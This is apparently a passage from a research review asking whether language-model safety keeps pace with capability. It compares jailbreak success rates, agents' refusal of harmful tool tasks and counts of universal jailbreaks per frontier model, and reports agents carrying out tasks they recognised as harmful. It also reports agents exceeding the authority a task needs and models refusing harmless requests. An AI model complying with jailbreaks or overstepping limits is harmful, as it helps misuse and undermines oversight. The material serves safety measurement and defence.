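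Two earlier agent studies don't show the trend. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analysed a large public competition, found little or no consistent link between capability and resistance to attack. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the models that did better work were also more likely to take harmful actions. Models differ in many ways besides capability, so comparisons like these can't isolate its effect.

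### Size, reasoning and training in 32 open models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tried to separate some of these differences. They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five sets of harmful requests. They used 56 known jailbreak techniques and four further attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, making 4.6 million calls to the models. A guard model judged each response nine times, and they used the majority verdict.

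Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families, so the results show no general link between size and safety. The effect of size is hard to isolate even within a family, because developers may train the larger and smaller models differently.

The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all reason before answering. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that built-in reasoning gives models a significant advantage. But those three models come from only two developers, and the distilled DeepSeek models, which also reason, were among the most vulnerable.

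Models that can switch reasoning on and off allow a better comparison. The table gives their attack success rates on one of the five test sets, excluding the four reasoning-style attacks. The last column counts a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. Li and colleagues scored their main results this way.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, final answer | Reasoning on, whole response |
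|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

Reasoning raised the average unsafe rate from 9.3% to 16.3% when the guard model judged the whole response. When it judged only the final answer, the average was 10.8%, so most of the increase came from responses with unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. Some of that reasoning may not have been harmful, since the guard model sometimes flagged reasoning that discussed a dangerous request before refusing it. Qwen3-32B gave fewer unsafe answers than Qwen3-8B with reasoning off but more with it on.

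Reasoning helped most against the strongest attacks. On one set of requests, these attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time with reasoning off and never with it on. Li and colleagues give examples in which a model began to comply with a request, then reconsidered and refused.

Training made some of the largest differences. DeepSeek had trained Llama 3.1 70B further on reasoning written by its own R1 model, a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The success rate of a mild attack on one set of requests rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. The model stayed the same size and gained the ability to reason at length, so neither a smaller size nor a lack of reasoning can explain the loss of safety. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal in every later stage of training. That would also help the larger models in a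 family if their safety problems come from getting more training in other skills.

Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking was among the three safest models overall, but its attack success rate was 4.4 times as high for jailbreaks that used the text encoding from Wei and colleagues' example. A model can therefore do well on average and still have a weakness that researchers described in 2023. Some of these jailbreaks also used other techniques, so the encoding may not account for the whole increase.

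### Agents with harder tasks

People also give more capable models harder tasks. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effort of planning makes agents less likely to refuse harmful tasks. They wrote 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones for agents with 53 simulated tools. The harmful tasks varied in how many steps they needed and how well their purpose was hidden. In one setting the agent chose its own tools, and in the other it received the right tool for each step.

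| Model | Harmful tasks refused, own choice of tools | Harmful tasks refused, tools supplied | Harmless tasks refused (own choice / supplied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 8.3% / 18.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 76.0% | 95.2% | 10.0% / 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 1.7% / 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.9% | 73.1% | 15.0% / 18.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
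| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 1.7% / 1.7% |

Every model refused less often when it had to choose its own tools. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the mental load of planning. Another possibility is that the supplied tools revealed the task's purpose, since a list of the right tools outlines the plan. When asked beforehand, the models identified the harmful tasks as harmful more than 99% of the time. As in the studies of tool calls, the models often didn't refuse tasks they could identify as harmful.

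The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one that reasons at length refused far fewer harmful tasks. The developer trained the two versions separately, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning weakened the model's earlier safety training, which would fit the losses that Li and colleagues found after distillation.

Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often on the longest tasks than on the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and argue that the models were failing to plan the long tasks rather than judging them better. The unreadable tables raised the same problem, since models failed to read them. If this explanation is right, a more capable successor would complete more of the long tasks and look less safe, even if its judgement had not changed. But a longer plan also contains more clues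 to its purpose, so some of the extra refusals could come from better judgement.

A capable model can also stop partway through a harmful task. About three-quarters of GPT-5's refusals came after it had started a task, and on average it carried out 14% of the harmful steps, compared with 69% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. *FORTIS* (2026), a test of whether agents take more authority than a task needs, found that more capable models were not consistently better at following limits they had read.

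### Strong models with very different safeguards

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index that plots models' refusal rates against their measured intelligence. The index combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The overall score also rewards answering harmless requests.

The plot can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of safeguards, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models without safety classifiers. Suppose a closed and an open model would each refuse 80% of harmful requests on their own, and the closed model's classifier blocks three-quarters of the rest. The closed model would score 95% and the open model 80%. If closed models also tend to be more intelligent, refusals would appear to rise with intelligence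 even though the underlying models were equally safe. This way of testing does suit the index's purpose, which is to reflect what someone trying to misuse each model would face.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI found that strong models varied very widely in their vulnerability to jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of harm. The table gives the number of universal jailbreaks they found among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an expert, along with the estimated cost of finding one by random search.

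| Model | Random | Expert | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The first two costs are lower bounds, because the true share could be as high as about 0.3% even though 1,000 random attempts found nothing. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

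Differences in recognising plain harmful requests don't explain the spread. When the researchers asked the models to label the requests, all four scored almost perfectly. The researchers counted a blocked request as a correct label. This favours Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's service blocked every plain request before the model could respond. But Google's service blocked almost none of the requests outside biology, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have recognised most of those itself.

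Comparing areas of harm within a single model holds its general capability fixed. Google's and SpaceXAI's services blocked at least 80% of plain requests about biology, and random search found no universal jailbreak in that area for either Gemini or Grok. It found some in every other area, where the two services blocked far fewer requests. This suggests that safeguards in particular areas made the difference. OpenAI's service blocked few requests about chemistry or explosives, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in those areas, so a service doesn't have to block requests in advance to prevent them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

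A newer model isn't always safer. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in every other area they found as many or more in Grok 4.5. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan used different attacks from the experts, so these rates don't show how much either company has improved since July.

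Neither the index nor the leaderboard isolates the effect of input format. Some of FAR.AI's attacks encoded a request or put it into structured data or an image, but always together with other techniques, and the overall counts combine all the attacks. Artificial Analysis' overall score likewise combines many kinds of request. Both can show that strong models differ in how well their safeguards work, but not whether the gap between prose and other formats is growing.

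### Why parity is hard to measure

It is hard to measure whether a safeguard keeps up with an ability, because the two have no common scale. The closest attempt is *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), which tested 18 open models on planning tasks for robots. As model size increased, the share of safe plans rose 0.45 times as fast as the share of workable plans (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.55). A separate measure of the models' intention to be safe hardly changed with size. The study attributes most of the gain in safety to better planning.

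This supports the view that safety lags behind ability, but a ratio below 1 doesn't always mean a growing gap. Suppose that across a family of models, accuracy on tables rises from 30% to 90% and the rate of safe responses to harmful tables rises from 80% to 95%. The ratio of the safety gain to the accuracy gain is $15/60 = 0.25$, yet unsafe responses have fallen by three-quarters, from 20% to 5%. Safe responses started high and can't exceed 100%, so they had less room to rise. The accuracy figures also depend on how hard the researchers made the questions.

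Researchers also can't easily measure how good a model is at dangerous tasks, because a full test would need a collection of dangerous answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) instead multiplies the share of dangerous questions a model answers by its accuracy on related harmless ones. A model that answers 40% of the dangerous questions and gets 70% of the harmless ones right scores 28%. The paper acknowledges that this overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

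### A test for each format

A more direct approach would compare ability and safety separately in each format. For model $m$ and format $f$, researchers could measure:

- $a_{mf}$, the share of harmless requests that the model answers correctly, with refusals counted as wrong
- $s_{mf}$, the share of harmful requests that get a safe response, among those the model understood.

They would then plot $s$ against $a$, with one line per format and one point per model. Here are three invented results for harmful requests written in an unusual notation. The models all respond safely to 97% of harmful requests in prose.

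| Model | Harmless requests right ($a$) | Safe responses ($s$): gap grows | Gap stays the same | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Large | 90% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

A falling line would support Wei and colleagues, because models would be learning to use the notation faster than they were learning to handle harm in it. A rising line would support the view that models become safer in a notation as they understand it better. A flat line would mean that ability made no difference to safety.

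Any measurement of the gap has to leave out requests that the model didn't understand. Otherwise, larger models would look less safe even if the gap stayed the same, simply because they understood more of the harmful requests.

Improving safety in one notation wouldn't fully answer Wei and colleagues, whose argument also covers inputs that a model has only just learned to read. Suppose the large model also reaches 65% accuracy in a second notation that the smaller models can't read at all. If it responds safely to only 60% of harmful requests in that notation, a new gap has opened even though the old one has closed. If it responds safely to 93%, its recognition of harm has probably generalized beyond particular formats. Researchers should therefore include some formats that only the strongest models can read, and check whether new formats start out safer with each generation of models.

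To isolate the effect of size, a developer would need to train models of several sizes on the same safety data with the same method, then test each with reasoning on and off. The Allen Institute for AI could do this with Olmo 3. The smallest models would need the most test requests, because requests a model doesn't understand can't be counted. At a safe-response rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points if the model understands all of 200 harmful requests, but about 10 points if it understands only 60.
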